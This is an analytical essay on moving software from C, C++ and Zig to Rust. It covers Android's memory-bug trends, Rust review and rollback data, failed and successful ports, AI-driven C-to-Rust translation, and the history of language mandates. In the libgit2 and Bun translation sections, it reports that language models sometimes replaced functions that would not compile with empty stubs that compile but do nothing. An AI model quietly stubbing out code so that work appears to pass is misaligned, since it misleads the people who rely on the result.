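Android probably has the fullest public record of a large project changing languages. Google began moving new code to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left the old C and C++ in place. It has since published counts of its memory bugs several times, and in 2025 it compared how Rust and C++ changes fared on their way into the product. The bug counts indicate how much the switch improved safety, and the comparison is the best evidence so far on how much work it takes to write Rust instead of C++.

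### Fewer memory bugs without a rewrite

Google had ruled out a full rewrite. Under the plan in its *Rust in the Android platform* (2021), programmers would write new low-level code in Rust and keep using Java where a garbage collector was acceptable. Even this plan took 18 months of preparation, during which only a few early projects used Rust. Google had to maintain new tools, update its tests and train its developers.

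The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) and Vander Stoep. The entry for 2020 and 2021 relies on a Google passage quoted in LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*.

| Year | Memory safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2020 and 2021 | – | More than half |
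| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The fall in memory bugs' share of vulnerabilities overstates the improvement a little, because it came partly from people finding more flaws of other kinds. Dividing each year's count of memory bugs by their share gives a total of about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019, 240 in 2022 and 150 in 2024. Other flaws made up about 70 of these in 2019, 150 in 2022 and 115 in 2024. If other flaws had stayed at 70, memory bugs would have been about a third of the 2024 total instead of a quarter. But the number of memory bugs still fell by 84%, and the total roughly halved.

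Memory bugs also tend to be the most severe. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. An attacker who exploits a permissions mistake usually gets one kind of data, but one who uses a memory bug to take control of a process gets everything that process can reach.

Google doesn't seem to have published a share for 2026 yet.

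### Why old code gets safer

Android's memory bugs fell quickly even though Android still contains a great deal of C and C++, because most bugs are in new code. When Google measured the age of Android's memory bugs for its 2021 post, about half were less than a year old. Testers, researchers and users gradually find the bugs in a piece of code, and programmers fix them. If nobody changes the code much, few new bugs replace them.

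Suppose programmers add 100 memory bugs at the start of every year, and people find and fix half of the remaining bugs during each year, so the bugs have a half-life of one year. In the long run people find 100 memory bugs a year, 50 from that year's code, 25 from the previous year's and so on. Now suppose that from one January the programmers write all new code in Rust, add no memory bugs, and change the old code only to fix it. People find 50 memory bugs that year, 25 the next and only about 3 in the fifth year, although all the old code is still there. If people also find 30 other flaws every year, memory bugs fall from 77% of all flaws found to 17% in the fourth year.

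In the simulation in its 2024 post, Google assumed that bugs last longer. If the average lifetime of a bug is λ years, the fraction still undiscovered after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google set λ at 2.5 years, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 years. After five years, e^(−2), or 14%, of the bugs remain undiscovered, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer bugs per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues implies a slower decline, by a factor of 3.4 over five years, or an average lifetime of about four years.

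The simulated project doubled in size every six years and took ten years to move its new code to safe languages. Its memory vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

Android did better than this model predicts. Its yearly count fell to 16% of the 2019 level in five years. With Google's assumed lifetime, the count would have fallen only to about 14% even if programmers had stopped writing unsafe code completely in 2019. But they were still writing it in 2022, when Android 13 was released with only about 21% of its new C, C++ and Rust code in Rust. Either bugs are found faster than Google assumed, as its data on the age of bugs suggest, or something other than the change of language also helped.

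Other changes may have contributed to the decline in Android's memory bugs. Over the same years, Google gave Android a memory allocator designed to resist attacks and expanded fuzzing, which is automated testing with huge numbers of random inputs. In 2022 Google argued that these tools could not account for the whole shift, because other projects had adopted them without a major change in their mix of bugs. It also warned that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. Nobody can say exactly how much of the decline was due to safe languages, because there is no comparable version of Android that got the same tools but kept writing new code in C++. Safe languages were probably the largest cause, since the share of memory bugs closely tracked the share of new code in unsafe languages for years.

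The half-life also depends on how hard people look for flaws. If they start looking much harder, they find a burst of flaws in old code before the number falls again. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that Android's November 2026 bulletin listed 216 flaws, compared with around 20 a month in 2022. The number varies a lot between bulletins, and this one included flaws in chip makers' parts, so it doesn't show that Android has become less safe. But its most prominent flaw was a buffer overflow in a C++ file that affected Android 14 to 17, so the bug had remained through at least three yearly releases.

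### One bug in five million lines

Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's Rust code, which Vander Stoep estimates at about five million lines. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with the historical figure he gives for Android's C and C++ of about 1,000 per million. These figures imply a 5,000-fold reduction, though he claims only "more than 1000x".

The one vulnerability is CVE-2025-48530, the overflow in CrabbyAVIF's unsafe code that Google caught before release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped an attacker because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program cannot access. The overflow was linear, meaning that the program wrote one byte after another past the end of its block. It would have reached the guard page, and the processor would have stopped the program there. An overflow that skipped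 ahead could have landed beyond the guard page.

The guard page also helped Google find the bug, because the program crashed instead of silently corrupting its memory. But the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed Google's response. Google has since corrected the reports and begun writing a training course on unsafe code. Scudo is Android's default allocator, but phone makers don't have to use it. The bug might therefore have been exploitable on some phones if it had reached them, so the near-miss is also evidence for hardening.

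A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain. If that much Rust contained 5.6 discoverable bugs on average, we would still see one or none about one time in 40 by chance, so the density could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines.

The Rust code is also young. Android had 1.5 million lines of it in 2022, so most of the five million are no more than about three years old. If the average bug lifetime is 2.5 years, people would have found roughly half of the bugs in code that is nearly two years old.

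Attackers and researchers may also have studied Android's Rust code less closely. They have examined its C++ media and Bluetooth code for well over a decade and know what kinds of mistakes to look for there. Nobody has measured the difference, but suppose each line of Rust has had a tenth as much scrutiny as each line of C++.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Rust vulnerabilities per million lines |
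|---|---|
| Google's estimate | 0.2 |
| The single bug was a lucky result | 1.1 |
| Half of the bugs are still undiscovered | 2.2 |
| Rust has had a tenth of the scrutiny | 22 |

The C and C++ figure needs adjusting too. It probably comes from Google's 2022 post, which gives a density of more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" components that attackers often target, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payments). Android as a whole is very unlikely to have had so high a density. At 1,000 per million lines, 20 million lines of C and C++ would contain 20,000 vulnerabilities, which would take about 90 years to find at the 2019 rate of 223 a year. Ten years at that rate comes to about 110 per million lines. This figure is rough, since the bulletins leave out less severe bugs and Android may have more than 20 million lines.

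Even with these adjustments, the density in Rust would be about a fifth of the density in C and C++. The real gap is probably much bigger, because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Google also compared Rust in sensitive components, such as the one that stores cryptographic keys, with C++ in sensitive components, so the published ratio is fairer than the figure for Android as a whole suggests. But new C++ with all the available checks would probably do better than Android's historical code.

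The evidence that unsafe Rust is safer than C++ is weaker. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as average Android C++, which has 110 vulnerabilities per million lines, they would contain about 22. Vander Stoep says this assumption greatly overestimates the risk, since Google has found only one. But if half of the 22 would still be hidden after a normal search, and people have searched unsafe Rust a tenth as hard as C++, they should have found about one by now. So the data don't rule out that unsafe Rust is as risky per line as C++. Even then, Rust would be about 25 times safer overall, because only 4% of it is unsafe.

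Some evidence from outside Google suggests that people find more such bugs when they look for them. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reported that Microsoft researchers using AI tools had found memory bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, some of which allowed ordinary safe code to trigger undefined behaviour. Almost every Rust program, including Android's, depends on those libraries. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) covers 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call code in other languages. Three were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day. Undefined behaviour isn't always exploitable, so these results don't directly contradict Google's count. But they do suggest that the count of one bug in five million lines is low partly because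 people hadn't searched much.

The first CVE for Rust in the Linux kernel was a data race in Binder, the driver that lets different parts of Android communicate, and it could only cause a crash, according to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*. Counting it would double Google's vulnerability density to 0.4 per million lines, though the five million lines Google counted may not include the kernel.

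Google also decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. Jesse Li-Yates, an independent researcher, sent Google 95 reports about its devices in about a year. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, says that Google closed eight of them as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities, then fixed the code in the places the reports had identified. This is one researcher's account of a dispute over payment. If Google has always handled reports this way, its totals would be too low, but the downward trend would still be real. The trend would be misleading only if Google had become stricter about memory bugs in particular, and the account gives no evidence of that.

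Time will solve part of the problem of exposure, because Google has begun using Rust in code that attackers care about a great deal. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes a Rust component in the Pixel 10's modem firmware that reads data arriving over the network. If code like that goes several years without a serious memory bug, it will be much harder to attribute the low density of memory bugs in Rust code to neglect by attackers.

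### Reviews and rollbacks

A safe language could still be a poor choice if its code took twice as long to produce. At Google, colleagues review each change to Android and may ask for several revisions before they accept it. If an accepted change breaks something, the team reverses it, which is called a rollback. Vander Stoep used these steps to compare Rust with C++ from 2023 to 2025.

He tried to make the comparison fair in three ways. He compared changes of similar size, using the size classes in Google's review software. He counted only changes by Android's own developers and left out code from other companies. Most of these developers are Google engineers, and many write both languages. He also followed the results for several years to see whether an early advantage faded. He excluded Java and Kotlin because programmers rarely use them for the same jobs as Rust and C++. A line of Rust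 does slightly more than a line of C++, so comparing changes of similar size biases the comparison against Rust.

Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Medium and large Rust changes were about a quarter as likely to be rolled back.

These results are plausible because a C++ reviewer has to work out which code frees each block of memory and whether any code might use it afterwards, while the Rust compiler checks this before review. The same checks should catch some mistakes that would otherwise cause a rollback. In a 2022 survey, Google's engineers also said that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct.

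But changes of the same size can differ in difficulty. Most of Android's Rust is in fairly new components, while many C++ changes alter code that is ten or fifteen years old and that much of the system depends on. Fifty new lines in a two-year-old service are easier to review than fifty lines in an old Bluetooth component, and less likely to break something elsewhere. Some of Rust's advantage could therefore come from where it is used rather than from the language itself.

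If that explained most of Rust's advantage, the advantage should have shrunk as Android's Rust code aged and more of the system came to depend on it. Instead, Rust's rollback rate kept falling. That is fairly good evidence for the language, though three years is a short time in the life of an operating system. Google could test this better by comparing changes that the same people make to Rust and C++ components of the same age.

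The bigger gap is that Google measured what happens after the code is written, so its comparison doesn't cover the time programmers spend writing, learning the language or waiting for the compiler, which is often slower for Rust than for C. Fighting with the compiler, a common complaint about Rust, also happens before the review begins. A change that needs fewer revisions may therefore have needed more work beforehand.

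Less review and fewer rollbacks could make up for extra time spent writing Rust, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose reviewing a C++ change takes eight hours, and four in every 100 changes are rolled back, which takes 40 hours each time. Then 100 changes take 800 hours of review and 160 hours of rollbacks, or 960 hours in total. If Rust cuts review time by a quarter and rollbacks to one in 100, the total falls to 640 hours. That saves 3.2 hours per change, so Rust takes less time overall only if each change takes less than 3.2 extra hours to write.

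Programmers also have to learn Rust first. If that takes 200 hours, and each change then takes an extra hour to write, the net saving is 2.2 hours per change, and the programmer recovers the 200 hours after about 90 changes. That might take a year for someone who writes Rust every day, or ten years for someone who uses it now and then.

The real numbers may be quite different. Time in review includes waiting, so a change that sits unanswered for two days doesn't take two days of work. Google's charts compare Rust with C++ but give no units for review time, so outsiders can't tell whether a quarter less review time means ten minutes or a day.

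A whole team may take years to become expert in Rust. Most of Rust's advantage in review time appeared between 2023 and 2024, about four years after Google started adding Rust support in late 2019, and Vander Stoep guesses that the team had become more expert by then. A company that starts today should see the gain sooner, because the tools are better and more programmers already know the language.

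Google has also found savings that don't appear in comparisons of code changes. Chromium's Rust QR code generator doesn't need a sandbox and ran 20 times faster after developers removed the one it had. On Android, the Rust software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio, could share an existing process instead of running in its own, which saved several megabytes of memory. Developers also no longer have to build and maintain sandboxes for such code.

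Google is hardly a neutral judge of its own programme. It gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars in 2024, and the Android team has an obvious interest in showing that its years of work were worthwhile. But Google's programmers write a great deal of both C++ and Rust, so the company would hurt itself by misjudging which language is quicker to work in. It also publicised the near-miss and counted it against Rust, although the bug never reached a public release.

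Google's figures make it likely that Rust takes less work than C++ to review and maintain, at least for new components in a company that has already trained its programmers. They don't show that it takes less work to write. The most useful addition would be data from another company on the time from starting a change to having it work, including changes by people new to Rust.

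## What it costs to move existing code

Google left Android's old C and C++ in place and relied on people gradually finding its remaining bugs. That works less well for a project whose old code still changes a lot, or whose users can't wait years. Such a project has to convert its old code, and better language design did little to reduce the work of turning a million lines of C into Rust.

### Why a rewrite is more than typing

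Old programs have many undocumented behaviors that other software relies on. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, lost one of them when its developers moved it from Zig to Rust in 2026. In Zig, as in C, programmers manage memory by hand. One Zig function handled text stored in two-byte units and ignored a stray byte at the end. The Rust function that replaced it panicked instead, so a slightly malformed text could crash the whole program, as Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

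A rewrite also adds logic errors. One line of Bun's Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion that the file had landed in the right place. The Rust version looked almost identical, and both compiled. But Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of finished builds. Those builds never added the file, and live reloading broke for some web developers.

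Moving a program piece by piece limits the damage from such mistakes, but the old and new parts then have to call each other through unsafe wrappers, which programmers have to write, maintain and eventually throw away. Moving everything at once avoids the wrappers but holds up other work. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port it by hand, without fixing bugs or adding features in the meantime. At $250,000 each, that is $750,000 in pay. He says the team would never have ported Bun by hand, and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

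Dan Wallach, who was running a US defence research programme on translating C, told Hurley (2024) that many organisations can't afford to pay enough people to rewrite their old code by hand.

### How curl gave up a Rust component

Even a nearly finished migration can fail. curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations, and about half of its vulnerabilities come from mistakes in C. In 2020 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began working with Sean McArthur, the lead developer of the Rust library hyper. They made it possible to build curl with hyper in place of its own C code for HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service sponsored the initial work.

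More than 95% of curl's tests soon passed with hyper, but the rest proved much harder. Stenberg (2024) reported in *Hyper, is it worth it?* that fifteen tests were still switched off 40 months after the first version went in. He had also removed the hyper code's support for HTTP/2, a newer version of HTTP, because he had misunderstood how to connect it to hyper. For six months, the hyper code had changed only to keep up with the rest of curl.

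McArthur wrote in *hyper in curl Needs a Champion* (2024) that funding was by then available for an engineer to finish the job, but that the project needed a company or Linux distribution willing to ship it. None came forward, and Stenberg removed the code that December. In *dropping hyper* (2024), on daniel.haxx.se, he said that no users had asked for it and that few developers were interested and also good at both C and Rust.

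Because hyper was optional, curl kept its C code and had to maintain two versions, so the project could save no work until it deleted one. Like buyers of routers, users who might have been safer had no easy way to see the difference. Matching hyper's behaviour did make curl's own HTTP code stricter, and curl still has two experimental components that use Rust libraries. But a tool that only made the Rust easier to write would not have solved Stenberg's main problems.

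### Two ways to translate C

A program can do some of this work. The older method converts each C construct into the nearest Rust equivalent by fixed rules, as C2Rust does. The newer one has a language model write the Rust that a Rust programmer might have written. Here is a C function that finds the largest number in a list, followed by simplified results of each method:

```c
int largest(const int *scores, int n) {
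    int best = scores[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (scores[i] > best) best = scores[i];
    return best;
}
```

```rust
// converted by rule
unsafe fn largest(scores: *const i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut best = *scores.offset(0);
    let mut i = 1;
    while i < n {
        if *scores.offset(i as isize) > best {
            best = *scores.offset(i as isize);
        }
        i += 1;
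    }
    best
}

// rewritten as a Rust programmer might
fn largest(scores: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    scores.iter().copied().max()
}
```

If the list is empty, the C function reads memory outside it. The first Rust version does the same, because `offset` moves a pointer without checking where it ends up. Rewriting the function this way adds almost no safety. The second version takes a list stored with its length and returns `None` when the list is empty.

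But the second version has a different interface, so any C code that calls it needs a wrapper. It is also harder to show that it does the same job, because a model can make a new mistake in every function, whereas a fixed rule needs checking only once. People usually test this by running the C code and the new version on the same inputs and comparing the results. For the empty list, the C code's behaviour is undefined, so there is nothing to compare with.

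### What the research programmes have achieved

The US defence research agency DARPA is paying several teams to automate the second method. The programme, TRACTOR, aims to produce code with the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results independently. By September 2026 it had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects (*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, 2026).

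Outsiders have had trouble comparing the tools. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a separate translation system, reports that the evaluation of TRACTOR's first 150 programs combined all the teams' results and did not show which team had failed on which program. The paper therefore tests its system on the programs that had caused the most failures.

Intel describes its entry in more detail in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). The tool translates one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that don't depend on others. A line at the top of each Rust file forbids unsafe code, so the compiler rejects any translation that uses it and the tool tries again. The tool then wraps the new Rust so that the remaining C can call it, and runs the tests on the combined program.

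TRACTOR's second set has 80 programs of 150 to 3,000 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 99% of the individual tests on the first attempt, but only 73 of the 80 programs passed all their tests. That number rose to 75 when the tool could use test results to try again. With GPT-5.4, it rose from 63 to 70.

Intel's larger experiment shows why the tests matter. Arvinte and Cornelius translated about 112,000 lines from libgit2, a C library for the version control system Git, and withheld its tests. The translation compiled and contained no unsafe code. The help command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of what was stored there. The model had also left some file operations as stubs, empty functions that compile but do nothing.

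Repairing it took eight hours of people's time and about $6.50 of model use. Afterwards the project's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. The repair was very cheap, but it is unclear how many other commands still had errors that the benchmark didn't reveal.

Many C libraries lack good tests, so Intel also had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 small libraries, at an average cost of $13.20 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches, the different paths the code can take. They guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. None of these libraries was longer than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius think that testing millions of lines would need a more careful design.

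### The ports of Bun and Ladybird

Two projects went further in 2026 and replaced code that people were using. Ladybird, an independent web browser, rejected Rust in 2024 because Rust is a poor fit for the web's object model, then tried Swift and gave up on it. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using AI coding agents to port part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine to Rust. The part he ported reads a script and turns it into instructions. He produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks and says the same work would have taken him several months by hand.

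Kling required the Rust and C++ versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. They did on more than 65,000 tests and when he browsed the web with both running side by side. To get identical output, he had the Rust code imitate the C++ closely, even where a Rust programmer would have written it differently. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default within days. It also kept the C++ version, so for now it has the same double maintenance as curl, but its Rust code has users.

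Bun was about twenty times larger, with 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then did a trial run on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and with instructions to look for mistakes.

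One reviewer caught a use-after-free bug that the Rust compiler had accepted. The new code had set a C library to close a connection later, then freed memory the library still needed. Rust couldn't prevent this because the pointer had passed into C.

As with libgit2, when a function wouldn't compile, the model sometimes replaced it with a stub, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this. He merged just over a million added lines after 11 days, once Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms. The suite has more than a million checks written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Few C projects have a comparable test suite.

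The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, less than a quarter of the $750,000 for three engineers. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. But the code is public, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on it since June.

### Undefined behaviour after the port

The day after the merge, somebody reported that safe code in the new Bun could cause undefined behaviour. The blog wiggels-dev.pages.dev (2026) explains the bug with a short program, which works roughly like this:

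```rust
fn init(text: &[u8]) -> PathString {
    // tells the compiler that the text will never be freed
    PathString { slice: unsafe { transmute(text) } }
}

let name = Box::new(*b"notes.txt");
let path = init(&*name);
drop(name);                      // frees the text
println!("{:?}", path.slice);    // compiles, but reads freed memory
```

The compiler would normally reject the last line. But `transmute` changes a value's type without checking that the change makes sense, and here it gave the reference to the text an unlimited lifetime. The Zig code had stored a plain pointer, and the model had reproduced it in Rust.

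The example proves that `init` was unsafe to call, but not that Bun ever called it in a way that read freed memory. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code step by step and reports undefined behaviour, detects the problem. Bun's developers fixed it by marking `init` as unsafe and documenting what callers must guarantee. Using proper lifetimes instead would have meant changing about 70 places in the code.

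That week the team added Miri checks for selected parts of Bun and fixed 36 security issues that an attacker could have reached, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of the project's changes. Some of these may well have come from the Zig version. By July about 4% of the Rust code was in unsafe blocks, roughly the same share as in Android.

The rest of the code has benefited from the change. By an estimate in the plan for the rewrite, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, one in three of the team's changes fixed a failure to free something after an error. Rust's ownership rules prevent most of those mistakes. Sumner counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed and 19 new ones that the port introduced, which the team has since fixed. Bun also ran 2% to 5% faster, even though the Rust version keeps bounds checks that the Zig version left out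 on Mac and Linux. Sumner attributes the speedup to the compiler, which can now optimise across the boundary between Rust and C++.

### A price for 100 million lines

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes a new non-profit that would use AI to move 100 million lines of code to Rust before 2030, in open-source libraries that much other software depends on. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, or about a dollar a line. Only $5 million of that is for AI services.

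| Project | Lines to translate | Model cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's libgit2 translation | 112,000 | About $2,500 | 2 cents |
| The Great Refactor (budget) | 100 million | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Bun | 535,496 | About $165,000 | 31 cents |

At Bun's price the AI bill would be $31 million, six times the amount budgeted for it, though still less than the $70 million set aside for staff. The staff would include 15 Rust engineers to check the translations, each responsible for about 1.3 million lines a year, or nearly 6,000 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends on automatic tests, which Bradley and Sastry admit may not be enough to show that a translation is equivalent to the original.

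The project's estimated saving is $2 billion. The estimate assumes that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix and has a 0.5% chance of leading to a $4.8 million incident, for an average cost of $27,000. To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory vulnerabilities, or 740 per million lines, which is close to Google's figure for the most heavily attacked parts of Android. At the rougher estimate of 110 per million for Android as a whole, the saving would be about $300 million, still three times the cost, provided people installed the new libraries.

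Maintainers and users might not adopt the new versions. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that maintainers may not know Rust and that many organisations run outdated software. They budget $10 million for grants to maintainers and want government purchasing rules to favour the new versions, which would address the lack of demand that ended curl's experiment.

### The rising price of staying put

Whether a port is worth its cost also depends on the cost of keeping the old code, which AI is raising too. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model that was unusually good at hacking to help them secure their software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to maintainers. In October, Krebs on Security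 reported that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any previous full year, and that the company attributed the volume to language models.

Both counts include flaws of every kind, but a new language would prevent only the memory bugs. Suppose a company owns a million lines of C with 110 memory bugs that people would normally find over ten years. At $3,000 each, fixing them costs $33,000 a year, while a port at Bun's price costs about $310,000, so the company keeps the C. If AI tools find all 110 in one year, fixing them costs $330,000 that year, about the same as the port. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the translation, which would favour keeping the C, and the damage from bugs that attackers exploit before they are fixed, which would favour the port.

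The pressure may not last, since old code that rarely changes gets safer as people fix its bugs, as Android's did. AI can write patches as well as find bugs, and Microsoft evidently had enough staff to deal with its share. The Glasswing backlog suggests that many maintainers lack the staff, and they would also struggle to check and adopt a Rust translation.

### What a year in production would show

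Translating old code into Rust now costs far less than it did, at least for projects with good tests. Nobody knows yet how much the translated code will cost to maintain. Bun released its first stable Rust version on 20 August, and Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues two weeks later, but that total doesn't show how many came from the port (Bun, 2026).

By August 2027, the stable version will have been in use for a year. Its developers could then compare the number of memory bugs found in the Rust code with the number found in the Zig version during its last year, adjusting for how hard people had searched. They could also count the logic errors that the translation introduced and the hours spent fixing them. The 19 logic errors known by July come to about 35 per million lines of Zig. If only a few more turn up, a port like Bun's will have been well worth the effort, but if hundreds do, much of the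 work of migrating will only have been postponed until after the release.

Even a good result would come from a project with an enormous test suite and a founder who wanted the change. A library like dnsmasq would be a harder test. It runs on home routers around the world, and Bradley and Sastry list it as having one main maintainer when researchers found serious memory bugs in it in 2017. If a translated library of that kind had few defects after a year, and its maintainer was still willing to look after it, the difficulty of migrating would no longer be a strong reason to stay with C.

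## Whether better tools or official pressure came first

No law required Google to adopt Rust or Sumner to port Bun. That favours the view that better tools changed the industry, though a company can also respond to a government warning without being ordered to. The NSA's guidance sheet of November 2022 was the first prominent call from a US security agency to move to memory-safe languages, so it can't have caused any earlier adoption.

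### Five decisions and one recommendation

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Mozilla | Began to sponsor Rust officially |
| August 2016 | Mozilla | Released a version of Firefox with a component in Rust |
| November 2018 | Amazon | Published Firecracker, a Rust program that keeps cloud customers' code apart |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | Its security team called publicly for a safer systems language |
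| Late 2019 | Google | Began adding Rust support to Android |
| October 2022 | Linux | Torvalds accepted the first Rust code into the kernel |
| November 2022 | NSA | Advised organisations to consider leaving C and C++ |
| December 2023 | CISA and its partners | Asked software makers for memory safety roadmaps |
| September 2026 | Microsoft | Gave Rust the same internal status as C++ |

All five organisations were using Rust, or arguing for something like it, before the NSA published its advice. Linux came last, about five weeks before the advice, but its developers had been reviewing Rust patches since April 2021. Rust 1.0 came out in May 2015, shortly before these decisions, and Firefox included some Rust a little over a year later. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) attributes the use of Rust in systems such as Firecracker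 and Mozilla's Servo to its combination of safety and speed.

Microsoft is the weakest of the five cases. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) dates a post by Microsoft's security team to July 2019, but a blog post isn't adoption. Rust joined C++, C# and TypeScript as a "Tier One" language at the company only seven years later, according to Slashdot's *Rust is Now a 'Tier One' Language at Microsoft* (2026), which quotes The Register. Official pressure could have helped during those years.

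So the NSA did not start the change, but the dates don't show that safe languages would have spread beyond these organisations without official pressure. In an older case, a government did more than recommend a safer language.

### Ada, Java and Rust

The US Defense Department developed Ada in the 1970s, when its systems used roughly 450 programming languages, and required it for new software from 1987. The department mainly wanted fewer languages and better engineering. Ada checks array indexes by default but lets programmers free memory by hand, so it prevents many but not all of C's memory bugs.

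A decade later, the US National Research Council reviewed the policy in *Ada and Beyond* (1997). The report found the requirement too broad because it covered all the software the department maintained, including office, logistics and medical systems. Companies already sold products for those purposes, mostly in other languages, and these products changed so quickly that Ada programs had trouble keeping up.

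The department also enforced its rule weakly. Many programmes ignored the process for requesting a waiver. Others chose one language for a whole system when a mix would have been better. The department also planned to stop investing in Ada tools and support by the end of 1997, although it still required the language.

The review found that Ada gave the department better software at a lower lifetime cost in weapons and other combat systems, which already contained more than 50 million lines of it. The reviewers recommended keeping the requirement for those systems and dropping it elsewhere. They also said the department should either spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and support, or about 30 cents for each existing line, or abandon the requirement. The department dropped the mandate altogether in 1997.

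Even companies that sold Ada tools welcomed the change. The defence journalist Keller quoted an executive at one of them, Rational Software, who thought the change might reduce the hostility many engineers felt towards the language because it was compulsory. A mandate can therefore add to the safety tax by making programmers resent the safe option.

Ada's record suggests that people complied with the mandate where the tax was already fairly low. Weapons programmers wrote most of their software from scratch and had Ada tools and experience. For payroll, the alternative to Ada was a finished product that somebody else had already paid to develop. This evidence is seriously limited, though, because the National Research Council said the available data on how languages affect projects were insufficient on their own, and it also relied on anecdotes and expert judgement.

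Java spread without an official mandate. Sun Microsystems released it in 1996, and within a few years it was one of the main languages for business software on servers. Early versions were much slower than C, partly because they interpreted programs instead of compiling them fully, and Java has always used a garbage collector. Businesses accepted this because their programs spent much of their time waiting for databases and networks, and because they had few servers relative to their number of programmers.

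Suppose a business runs its order system on 20 servers at $5,000 a year each, and Java needs twice as much processor time as C++. The business needs 20 more servers, which cost $100,000 a year in total. If it has 20 programmers at $250,000 a year each, Java pays for itself if it saves them 2% of their time. For the company with 100,000 busy servers, the same doubling would cost $500 million a year, the cost of 2,000 programmers.

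Most of these businesses probably chose Java because they wanted programs that ran on any machine, a large library of ready-made parts and fewer crashes, not because they wanted to stop attackers. They got memory safety as well. But Java was rarely used for kernels, browser engines or device drivers, where its slowness and pauses mattered more, and those were the programs that still had memory bugs when Rust appeared.

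Rust spread into that remaining area, where its slowdown was usually small. It has spread much less in car and factory software, even though a 10% slowdown would seldom rule it out there, so a small slowdown isn't enough by itself to get a language adopted.

The three histories suggest that adoption depends more on the total burden on the adopter than on whether anyone requires it. Three cases can't prove this, especially since they differed in many other ways. For example, Sun promoted Java heavily, and Ada's main customer was a single government department that was also its regulator.

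### What official pressure added after 2022

There is no public tally of how many companies published the roadmaps that CISA and the FBI wanted by the start of 2026, which would be the clearest thing to check. The nearest substitute is the number of signers of CISA's Secure by Design pledge, which rose from 68 when the pledge began in May 2024 to 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

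When the pledge had 248 signers, Jack Cable, who helped lead the effort at CISA, told The Record that it had "exceeded expectations". That is a good result for a voluntary programme, but signing is weak evidence of progress on memory safety. One of the pledge's seven goals is to reduce a whole class of vulnerabilities, and a company can meet it by tackling SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into something like a web form, without changing its C code.

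In mid-2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from ten companies. None had memory safety in the title, and most were about logins. This is weak evidence, because a report can discuss memory safety without naming it in the title, and some signers published their progress elsewhere. CISA also said that it did not enforce the pledge or verify that companies kept it.

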